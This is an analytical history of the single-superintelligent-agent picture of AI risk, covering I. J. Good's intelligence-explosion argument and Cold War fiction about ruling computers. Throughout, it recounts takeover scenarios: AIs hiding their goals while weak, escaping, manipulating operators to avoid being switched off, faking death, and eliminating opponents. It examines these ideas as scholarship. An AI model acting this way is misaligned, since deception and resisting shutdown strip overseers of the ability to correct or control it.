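# The single superintelligent agent in AI risk thought: where the picture came from and how it shaped research

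## What the single-agent picture claims

The single-agent picture is a view of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in which one machine improves itself, pursues one set of goals and comes to dominate the world. Versions of it go back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote from 1959 onwards about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines. Among its critics, Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on advanced AI at Oxford, called it the "unitary-agent frame" in a 2023 essay, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call it the "monolithic singularity" in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*.

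In the shortest version of the story, a laboratory builds a machine that is better than the laboratory's own engineers at designing AI. The machine improves its own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier. Its goal differs slightly from the one its makers intended, and it hides the difference while it is still weak. By the time anyone tries to switch it off, it has copies elsewhere and can outmanoeuvre every company and government that might stop it.

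Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company, Galvanic, builds an AI, Sable, which ends up with strange preferences that nobody wanted. Galvanic sees warning signs and carries on. A note on the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, calls this "in a sense, the point of no return", because it is too late once such an AI escapes. Another note, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares chose an especially slow version so that readers could follow it. They could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and they consider a direct leap to superintelligence entirely plausible. They say the story has only one AI as smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic", so the single AI is partly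 a forecast.

### Five claims in one story

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails and what it costs to deny it. The same treatment suits the wider story, which contains at least five claims:

1. The system is an agent: it chooses actions in order to bring about some outcome.
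2. Its goals are coherent: they fit together well enough to guide everything it does.
3. It improves itself: it uses each gain in ability to produce the next, in itself or in successors that keep its goals.
4. Only one such system matters: no rival comes close enough to check it.
5. It gains control: it ends up deciding what happens to everyone else.

Each of these claims can be true while others are false. An intelligence explosion (rapid growth in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines) could happen across thousands of competing firms. Progress would be as fast as in Sable's story, but no single machine would improve itself beyond the rest or take control. A single power could also win without being a machine, if a government used obedient AI tools to pull far ahead of its rivals and subdue them.

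At each step in the history from Good to the language model agents of 2026, one can use the list to check which of the five claims an author made, which the author left open, and which later readers added.

### Agents and coherent goals

An agent here means a system that chooses actions according to what it expects them to bring about. A chess program is an agent within the game, but a program that translates a sentence and then stops is hardly one. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that even a superb translator, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, gives us little to gain from treating it as something that plans for future states of the world.

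Some critics doubt that present systems are agents, even those sold as agents. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) argues that much "agentic AI" only appears to have agency, because of complex programming or the abilities of language models. This objection is weaker when the concern is risk, because a system that reliably takes steps towards an outcome, and finds new steps when someone blocks the first ones, will have much the same effects whether or not it has real agency. Chalmers similarly measures intelligence by behaviour alone for the purposes of his argument.

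The usual way to make "coherent goals" precise is with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An ideal agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. Suppose outcome A scores 10, B scores 4 and C scores 0. One action leads to B for certain, so its expected utility is 4. Another leads to A or C with equal chances, so its expected utility is half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5. The ideal agent therefore chooses the second action, even though it might lead to C.

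Not every set of preferences can be scored this way. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the number for A would have to be higher than itself, so no utility function fits. A group's majority preferences can form such a cycle even when no member's own preferences do. For example, if three members rank the outcomes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Drexler points out more generally that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function. Each AI in a collection could therefore satisfy the first claim while the collection as a whole fails the second.

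Coherence alone is also less alarming than the single-agent picture suggests. A translation service that aims only to translate the page in front of it well has a coherent goal but no reason to seize control of infrastructure. The picture depends on coherent goals that also concern the state of the world at large over a long time. Drexler argues that high intelligence does not by itself imply such goals. People may still build systems that have them, or training may produce them by accident, but either claim needs a further argument.

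### Superintelligence and takeoff

Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all areas, though authors differ on how greatly. Chalmers suggests a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives a more testable definition. It describes a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

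Neither description requires a machine with aims of its own. Genewein and colleagues do, however, base their account on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that applies to agents, meaning things that act and collect rewards. The score averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. A high score shows that an agent does well at whatever task it is set, but not that it has a lasting goal.

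Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on a community website where much of this debate took place, distinguishes a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one by speed alone. Chalmers allows decades for each step from human-level AI to superintelligence, calls that conservative, and notes that some people would say days for the last step. Speed matters to the fourth claim because a leader who finishes in days leaves rivals no time to catch up. But speed alone does not establish that claim, since a whole industry can also move fast.

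Careless wording does the most damage in the third claim, self-improvement. Chalmers's premises say that there will be AI of human level, that it will lead to AI somewhat above human level, and that this will lead to superintelligence. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers writes that "each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn". This wording allows the systems to come from many places. The premises don't cover goals, the number of machines or who ends up in charge, so a reader could accept the whole argument and still reject all five claims.

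Drexler argues that an intelligence explosion does not require a machine that rewrites itself. Advances in AI make it possible to automate human tasks one after another, and these will include the tasks that people still do in AI research. As they are automated, the research will speed up. Drexler calls this kind of recursive improvement "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents". Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one path to superintelligence, alongside further scaling, new kinds of algorithm and the formation of large groups of AIs. They add that these paths may run at the same time and reinforce one another.

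### What counts as one, and what counts as control

The fourth claim depends on counting AIs, which is hard to do with software. Sable is one AI in the book, yet AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with a retelling of it, quotes a passage in which Sable "performs better the more machines it runs on in parallel". Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. They set their standard at the level of large human groups partly to avoid drawing a line between an individual and a collective.

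A more useful criterion is whether the copies share goals and act together. Genewein and colleagues describe two forms a society of superintelligences might take. One is a vast collective of similar sub-agents that constantly share knowledge and cooperate extremely closely. The other is a changing population of very different systems that organise themselves through something like a market. Both contain enormous numbers of running programs, but only the first counts as one agent in the single-agent picture.

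The last claim, that the system would gain control, depends on its rivals' abilities as well as its own. A system could outperform tens of thousands of experts and still control nothing if its rivals had systems nearly as good. Genewein and colleagues warn that superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, since physical and mathematical limits would still apply. Later writers therefore needed a separate concept for the lead that turns ability into power, and Nick Bostrom called the resulting world order a singleton. The absence of a single winner would not guarantee safety either. Chalmers lists "an arms race of warring machines" among the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

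Someone who gives each of the five claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give the complete story only about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). This is a reason to be cautious about any detailed scenario, but it is a poor reason for comfort, because the 33 per cent covers only cases in which all five claims hold. In some of the other cases, the government with obedient tools or the warring machines could do terrible harm.

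### A charge of falsehood and a charge of steering

Critics of the single-agent picture argue that it is false and that it steered research. These are different charges, though critics often make them in the same paragraph. The second is that the picture led researchers to focus on questions such as how an ideal agent would reason or how to give it the right goal, and to overlook others, such as what happens when many AIs and institutions interact.

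Evans and colleagues describe the traditional vision as "a single, titanic mind" that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence, and call it "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. They also cite experiments with the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose written reasoning contains something like a debate between different perspectives. Experimenters who deliberately amplified this debate found that it accounted for part of the models' advantage on hard problems.

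These arguments do not justify "almost certainly." The evidence is more about how intelligence works than about who will hold power. A machine with a debate inside it could still satisfy all five claims, just as a cabinet argues and then acts as one government. The historical argument is a suggestive analogy, but AI programs can copy themselves exactly and share what they learn faster than any human society has.

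The second charge, that the picture steered research, appears where Evans and colleagues write that the old framework "leads to policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". In that form it depends on the first charge, because the policies are well aimed if the technology is coming. But the picture could have steered research badly even if the first charge is wrong. Suppose that a takeover by one machine and a catastrophe among many AIs were equally likely and equally bad. If nine in ten researchers worked on the takeover, the field would be neglecting the other risk, even though the picture that led them there described a real danger. Supporting the second charge does require evidence that the picture shifted people's attention, and a reason to think that the neglected questions deserved more of it.

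Drexler's position is close to this. The 2023 essay grants that the frame of a superintelligent agent with narrow goals "has been productive", and wants agentic concerns to keep informing AI development, but objects to what the frame leaves out. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of AI research in general. They argue that the dominant approach develops agents that treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback, even though the arrival of those agents changes how everyone else behaves. They want researchers to test AI among other parties that adapt to it. Because their criticism extends beyond writing on AI risk, it complicates the claim that takeover stories steered safety research. If engineers with no interest in those stories also think in terms of a lone agent and its environment, safety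 researchers may have picked up the habit elsewhere.

The single-agent picture can also define AI risk for people who reject it. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, holds that the basic danger of superintelligence is the raw power it will confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. That danger does not require a machine that slips out of control. Many people find a rogue machine implausible, and Nielsen thinks this has led them to dismiss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) altogether.

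Conversely, a false picture may do no harm to research, or may even help it, just as physicists learn from imagining frictionless surfaces. One of the main disputes between critics and defenders is whether the lone agent was a simplification of this kind.

Some critics challenge these ideas by pointing to their origins. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* objects that the standard definition of existential risk is "bound up with" a set of ideologies that critics call TESCREAL, whose T stands for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance human beings. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, replies that the real disagreement is about facts: people who believe that AI might drive humanity extinct within thirty years worry about AI, and people who do not believe it worry more about climate change. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky, who wants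 an indefinite pause in AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers delay deadly, share many background assumptions. Since they still reach opposite conclusions, the origins of their ideas cannot show which of them is right.

Drexler's remark that the rational agent began as an idealised model of human decision makers has the same limit. It explains why the assumption came so easily, but a model economists made for people might still fit a machine engineers build to pursue goals. A historian can use an idea's ancestry to decide where to look for unexamined assumptions, which Brennan grants are easily missed by people who mostly talk to those who share their outlook. Finding out whether the assumptions are true requires studying how AI systems develop and behave, while their influence on research has to be traced through what people chose to study, what they passed over, and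 the reasons they gave at the time.

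## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1970

The fear that machines might outgrow people is older than the computer, and the first people to express it wrote about many machines rather than one. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of such ideas up to 1993, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. He thought each improvement gave machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for them what intellect had done for the human race. He wanted people to destroy every machine. In his account, the threat comes from a whole population of machines that evolves as a species does, rather than from any particular machine.

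The mathematician John von Neumann came closer to Good's idea. In 1948 he proposed that automata above a certain level of complexity could copy themselves or construct "higher entities", while those below it could build only simpler machines. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949 he called this threshold a "critical size", beyond which the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex than itself. Von Neumann was describing a chain of increasingly complex machines, which need not be increasingly intelligent, since a machine could be more complicated than the one that built it without being better at solving problems.

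In 1951 Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect "the machines to take control". Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. The documentary film-maker James Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, that the two had already discussed intelligent machines during that work.

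### The lecture at IBM

Good's own argument first appeared in a few lines at the end of a lecture on neural networks that he gave at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it, Good mainly assessed the perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed to learn to tell shapes apart without a programmed definition of each one. He listed the choice of a good name among Rosenblatt's main contributions and noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, but he thought the line of work reasonable.

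Good expected an efficient artificial intelligence to combine a general-purpose computer, for the kinds of thinking that people had fully analysed, with partly random networks for the rest. He considered it more likely than not that someone would build "a really useful" artificial brain within the next century. If someone did, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years.

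Good then argued that once someone had designed a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", people could set it to work designing a better one. At this point, he said, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so it would be important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

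The 1958 lecture also contains an early argument about takeoff. Good thought that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it came close to a critical size, so he expected the world to pass quickly from having no very good machine to having "a great many exceedingly good ones". He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, since that work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

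Good returned to the economics in 1962, in an essay that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Good thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978, and he put the cost at about $500 million (10^8.7 dollars), give or take a factor of ten.

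The lizard argument explains why Good expected so little delay between an ordinary mind and an extraordinary one. If most of the expense lies in reaching human intelligence at all, anyone who can afford a mediocre artificial mind can nearly afford a brilliant one. Good offered the argument as a guess, based on the observation that human evolution took only about a million years out of billions. The time evolution took may be a poor guide to what a machine costs to build.

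### From a better designer to an explosion

The version that everyone quotes is a single paragraph by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has five steps:

1. Suppose there is an ultraintelligent machine, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
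4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The paragraph gives no reason to believe that anyone will build such a machine. Good argued for that elsewhere and got the dates wrong. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and by 1970, as Muehlhauser records, he had moved his estimate to about 1994, give or take ten years. He was optimistic even for the period. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected machines with the intelligence of an adult human within twenty years. Good's errors suggest that he underestimated how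 hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't test the rest of his argument, which assumes that the machine already exists.

The third step, that the machine could improve on its designers' work, does not follow from Good's definition alone. He defines the machine as surpassing any single person at every intellectual activity, but large organisations design advanced computers, using specialists, laboratories and decades of accumulated results. A machine could surpass each engineer in a company and still fall short of the company as a whole. Genewein and colleagues avoid this gap by setting their standard for superintelligence at tens of thousands of coordinated experts. Good could reply that a machine able to surpass the cleverest person could also run in many copies. That is plausible, but his argument would then depend on the copies and the means to run them.

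Design is only partly intellectual work, because someone has to pay for the new machine, manufacture it and test it. If each one costs $100 million, as in Good's lecture, even a brilliant design may take years to reach production.

The fourth step is the weakest. Even if each machine can design a better one, ability might not grow explosively, and it might even approach a limit. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor adds 20 points, the next adds 10, the next 5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 140. If each machine is instead 20 per cent better than the last, the score after ten generations is about 619. Good's third step is true in both cases, but only the second resembles an explosion.

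Even in the second case, the speed of growth depends on how long each generation takes. If each takes five years, a gain of 20 per cent per generation comes to about 3.7 per cent a year, a rate that some national economies have sustained for decades. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, because the designers think faster, the gains accumulate within a short period. Good's conclusion holds only if improvements stay large as designs get better and do not take too long.

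Von Neumann's phrase "critical size" suggests a comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that can split others. The reaction grows if each split causes on average more than one further split, and dies out if it causes fewer. An intelligence explosion similarly depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next, but Good's paragraph does not estimate this quantity. Yudkowsky, writing nearly fifty years later, treated the paragraph as raising exactly this problem, which he described as the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment", and other writers have put it into equations.

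The AI researcher François Chollet raised another objection in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, where he argued that most intelligence resides in culture and not in individuals. On this view, a brilliant machine by itself would gain less than Good supposed, much as a brilliant child would learn less without books or teachers. The article annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, particularly its use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. Aaronson thought the theorem was no basis for useful conclusions about the limits of AI. Real design problems are full of patterns that a better designer can exploit.

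The point about culture still holds despite this criticism, but it limits Good's argument less than Chollet's title suggests. A machine that has read the world's technical literature has already acquired much of the culture, and a population of machines could add to it. The explosion would then look more like the systemic kind Drexler describes.

Human intelligence could fall far behind even if improvements do not continue endlessly, as long as the few that occur are large. In the first numerical example, if 100 is already far beyond any human, a ceiling at 140 would still leave humans far behind. But the argument does not justify Good's word "unquestionably".

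### The parts that readers leave out

Barrat points out that quotations of Good's 1965 argument almost always leave out its beginning and its end. One online collection, for example, stops at the claim that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, and omits the condition that it be docile. Without that condition, which nobody knows how to meet, the quotation reads like a promise.

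Good's condition is odd because the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, so the method of control comes from the thing they need to control. This is nearly circular, but a machine that starts out cooperative might help its makers keep it, or its successors, that way. If it starts out uncooperative, or only appears cooperative, its advice is worthless, and the makers might not be able to tell. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician, later complained in *Technological Singularity* that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would not be humankind's "tool".

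Good's other writings contain different ideas about safety. In the IBM lecture, people give the machines a good aim at the start, and in 1970 they monitor the machines' motives as they go along. In 1982, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good considered building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems that stood in the way of an ethical machine. He never combined these ideas into a single plan, and the first conflicts with the last, because people who must choose the right aim before building the machine cannot leave the ethics until afterwards.

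The missing opening sentence is "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Barrat takes Good to mean that humanity faced so many tangled problems, including the nuclear arms race and pollution, that only better thinking could save it. The paper gives this reading some support, since Good wrote that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with problems "created by microbes and men". The opening sentence reverses the lesson usually drawn from the paragraph that follows it, because someone who believes that survival depends on building the machine soon has a reason to hurry, even while admitting that nobody yet knows how to keep it under control.

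Good also estimated the machine's value. He took another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that a million times this might not be extravagant for an ultraintelligent machine. He added that the sign was uncertain, so the machine might instead cause an enormous loss. The calculation is half a joke, but in it Good treats the machine as an investment whose possible returns justify a very large outlay, while admitting that it could ruin everyone.

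Most of the paper is about the brain. Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine required a better understanding of human thought, so he offered a "subassembly" theory of it. The theory modified the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that concepts correspond to the activity of large groups of nerve cells. As Good had explained in the IBM lecture, each cell could belong to many such groups, so a limited number of cells could represent a far larger number of ideas.

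From this Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and that the theory would only partly explain its behaviour. He also thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", performing an enormous number of operations at once. This forecast has held up much better than his dates. It also differs from the later picture of a machine that reads its own program and rewrites it line by line. A machine that its makers could only partly explain might also find its own circuits hard to improve. Good's argument requires the machine to be a good enough engineer to design a better one, which it could do without being able to rewrite its own circuits.

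### One machine or many

The title of the 1965 paper refers to the first ultraintelligent machine, but does not specify how many would follow or whether the first would rule the others. In the mechanism Good described, each generation of machines designs the next. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and declined to guess what principles they would use. The IBM lecture had already ended by describing a great many excellent machines.

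Good described improvement within a single machine, but kept it separate from the intelligence explosion. In the lecture, he defined learning as a change that an organisation with an aim makes to its own procedure, based on experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making such changes is itself a procedure, "of type II", which a system can also learn to improve, and so on upwards. He suggested that an automaton could reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences, and so improve without any outside response. This comes close to recursive self-improvement, but Good used it to speculate about the layers of the brain's cortex. When he discussed the explosion, he wrote about one machine designing another.

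A machine that changes its own procedures in pursuit of a goal may well keep that goal, but one that designs a successor has to give the successor a goal, and may choose a different one or fail to transfer its own. After ten generations, the machines might have many different goals. The single-agent picture depends on the goals surviving each step, and Good gives no argument in his paragraph that they would.

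In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) repeated his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He also responded to the suggestion that people could simply switch the machine off, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length. Good replied that the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well. It could choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could then have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites who broke textile machinery, and finally have them imprisoned or executed.

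This takeover by one machine contains much of the later picture, since the machine foresees an attempt to stop it and acts early to prevent it. But it gains power as an ambitious official would, through people who keep accepting its advice, and it needs no secret weapon or sudden leap in ability. Good made the comparison himself, writing that people must watch the machines' motives "just as we should with politicians". A machine could gain power this way even if there were many others, as politicians do.

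When Good imagined the world after human extinction, he again wrote of many machines rather than one. A "society of machines" would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, nobody would be there to take an interest in it. Good assigned this "zombie" world a utility of zero. He ranked it above many past human societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, because he judged their utility to be negative. Few later writers on AI risk would have ranked them that way, but the passage shows that Good could picture a machine future without a single ruler.

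Good clearly made only part of one of the five claims in the single-agent picture, that machines would produce better machines. He assumed that machines could have aims but did not argue that those aims would be coherent or lasting. He thought that machines might take control and described how one could begin to do so. He did not claim that only one machine would matter, and several times he wrote the opposite.

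### Code-breaking, defence work and the word "survival"

Good spent most of the years before the 1965 paper in secret government work. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he joined the code-breakers at Bletchley Park in 1941 and served as their main statistician under Turing and then two other leaders. He was also one of the main users of Colossus, an early electronic computer built to break German ciphers, and produced more than half the theory for its use. After three years at the University of Manchester, he worked from 1948 to 1959 for Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, and then until 1962 for the Admiralty Research Laboratory. Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, describes the move from Manchester as a return to classified work.

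From 1962 to 1964 Good was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), an American research organisation that works for the government, and his famous paper took shape there. According to a note to the paper, transcribed in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he based it on talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. In the note he also thanks Euthie Anthony of IDA for the typing. Good moved to Oxford afterwards, and later to Virginia. By then he was well enough known for his predictions about thinking machines that Arthur C. Clarke used his name in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

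The records show that Good developed the argument while working for military and intelligence bodies in the years around the Cuban missile crisis, but not that this work shaped it. Barrat suggests that it did, because computing machines had helped to save Britain in the 1940s and Good may have hoped that a far better machine would save everyone from the dangers of the 1960s. Barrat presents this as a link "in my mind", made after talking to a friend of Good's about the events that moved Good most, including the war and the Holocaust.

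Good's own explanation was more technical. In the interview with Banks, as Barrat reports it, he traced the paper to his interest in artificial neural networks and his assessment of the perceptron for IBM. The lecture and the paper support this, since both are mostly about nerve cells. The two explanations are compatible. Good could have concluded from neural networks that the machine was possible, and from the war and the arms race that people needed it. The paper's omission of Colossus is not evidence against Barrat's explanation, because the code-breakers had sworn to keep their work secret and the government did not begin to lift the secrecy until 1974.

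The best evidence for a Cold War influence comes from much later. When Barrat visited Virginia after Good's death in 2009, Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Barrat's book traces the change to a short third-person autobiography that Good wrote in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, and that Pendleton passed on. In it Good wrote that his sentence about survival dated from the Cold War, and that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

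The only source for the remark is therefore a private document that one author made public. It is still Good's own statement, and it is better evidence for linking the sentence to its period than any guess about Bletchley Park. His reason is also relevant to the single-agent picture. In 1970 he had mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised cooperation between countries, but by 1998 he thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

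## Central machine minds in Cold War fiction, 1950 to 1984

While Good was working out his argument, novelists and film-makers were telling stories in which a giant computer runs a country's defences or economy and people lose control of it. These stories are less uniform than some critics imply when they say that the single-agent picture owes more to fiction than to any argument. Several of the machines lack features that the picture requires.

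### The computers behind the stories

The first computers were so large and expensive that people expected very few to be built. Good told Banks that at Manchester, just after the war, he had thought one computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles. He said many others made the same mistake.

The most imposing computers of the 1950s belonged to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, an American network for defence against Soviet bombers. In *The Closed World* (1996), the historian Paul Edwards treats films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* as part of the same Cold War culture as the military's computers. *Eindämmung*, a later German version of part of the book, describes how SAGE came about. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun as the controller for a Navy flight simulator. By 1948 the Navy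 was threatening to withdraw funding. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force urgently wanted a way to track incoming aircraft, and it rescued the project.

The first SAGE centre began work in 1958, and all 23 sectors were operating by 1961. The system cost between $5 billion and $12 billion in total. Each centre was a windowless four-storey block with concrete walls two metres thick. Its computer weighed 270 tonnes, contained about 58,000 vacuum tubes and had a duplicate in case it failed. The computer combined radar reports, tracked every aircraft in its sector and sent interception courses directly to the fighters, which flew themselves close to the target unless the pilot intervened.

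Even so, people at SAGE's screens decided what to do about an intruder. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, likewise describes the computers as assistants to human operators, and counts nearly two dozen command systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most descended from SAGE. SAGE was also a network rather than a single machine. According to MITRE, which worked on it, the full network had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres. Later systems were more centralised, and the Air Force eventually put the computers for managing a nuclear war inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado.

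SAGE was also easy to jam, and long-range missiles had made it obsolete by the time it was complete. Edwards thinks it worked better as ideology than as defence, because trying to shield the country made people feel less helpless. Storytellers kept the promise of total control but left out the jamming and most of the operators. Real failures were more mundane than the fictional ones. Tech Monitor's review of Edwards's book recounts that in 1979 American warning computers reported a Soviet missile attack, and alarmed officers then found a training tape still mounted on one of the drives.

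### What the fictional machines do

| Work | Machine | How it gains power | Other machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) | Computers that plan the world economy | People rely on their plans, and they quietly remove opponents from influence | Four, one for each region, working in harmony |
| D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (1966) | A computer in charge of American missiles | The government hands it the missiles, and it threatens to fire them | Joins with its Soviet counterpart |
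| Harlan Ellison, "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | AM, a computer for running a world war | It becomes conscious and kills all but five people | American, Russian and Chinese machines become one |
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | HAL 9000, which runs a spaceship | It already controls the ship, and kills most of the crew | A twin on Earth |
| Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | A program that breaks into computers | It spreads in secret and makes itself more intelligent | One program on many computers |
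| *WarGames* (1983) | A computer that simulates nuclear war | The military puts it in place of missile crews who might refuse to fire | No rival |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Skynet, a defence network | The military trusts it with its weapons, and it starts a nuclear war | No rival, but an army of robots |

In most of these stories, people give the machine its power before it does anything wrong. The Dissolve's *Part Eight*, an essay on such films, quotes the reason for building Colossus in the 1970 film of Jones's novel: a computer that "knows no fear, no hate, no envy" should protect the country better than people can. (The novel's machine shares its name with the code-breaking computer that Good had used, which was still secret in 1966.) Colossus then discovers a similar Soviet system and, according to Strange Horizons, begins bringing it up to its own level. Together they use both countries'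 missiles to take over the world. Colossus prevents war, as its makers asked, but does so by ruling the people who might start one.

The merger offers a different route to a single ruler. The fourth claim in the single-agent picture, that no rival comes close enough to check the machine, usually depends on one machine pulling far ahead. Colossus has a near equal, and the two combine. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* notes that the film's machine changes its name to Unity after the merger. Ellison's AM also forms from the machines of rival powers. If machines can join forces, a balance between them would not protect anyone.

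*AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas, summarises the novel as an arms race between two superpowers, in which one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet. It leaves out that the two machines combine, so in its version a single machine wins.

Asimov's machines resemble the politician-like computer that Good imagined in 1970. Small errors keep appearing in the world's economic plans. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the machines are making them deliberately, and that members of an anti-machine movement lose their positions as a result. The machines must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that losing the machines would harm humanity. Asimov leaves open whether this is a disaster, though Calvin is content with it.

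HAL is the most famous of the seven but fits the picture least. It does not improve itself and has no ambitions beyond its mission. In *Hal, the Computer*, the scientist Andrew Boyd attributes its murders to inner conflict, which is nearly the opposite of a coherent goal. HAL also has something close to a rival, a twin computer on Earth. Controllers run the same problem on the twin and find that HAL has made a mistake. The surviving astronaut later disconnects HAL.

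Ryan's P-1 comes closest to the full picture. It starts as a program that can only learn to break into new systems and spread, then finds ways to raise its own intelligence. It seeks to preserve itself and acquire resources, and it fakes its own death so it can grow unnoticed before turning on people. Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 story, also hides its aims while it is weak and spreads through copies.

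Writers had other models, such as Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which a whole population of robots destroys humanity. The central computer suited stories about nuclear war because such a war already seemed to depend on a few command posts. It also gave film characters a single machine to argue with and try to shut down.

### Cade's argument from rivalry

C. Maxwell Cade reached a similar conclusion in his non-fiction book *Other Worlds Than Ours*, published the same year as Jones's *Colossus*. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the passage at length. Cade thought that only a major national effort could produce a machine with superhuman thinking ability, and that a state which had paid for one would want to use it to decide national policy. If the state limited the information the machine received, the machine would make poor decisions, but if it did not, it would in effect have surrendered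 the country to the machine's judgement.

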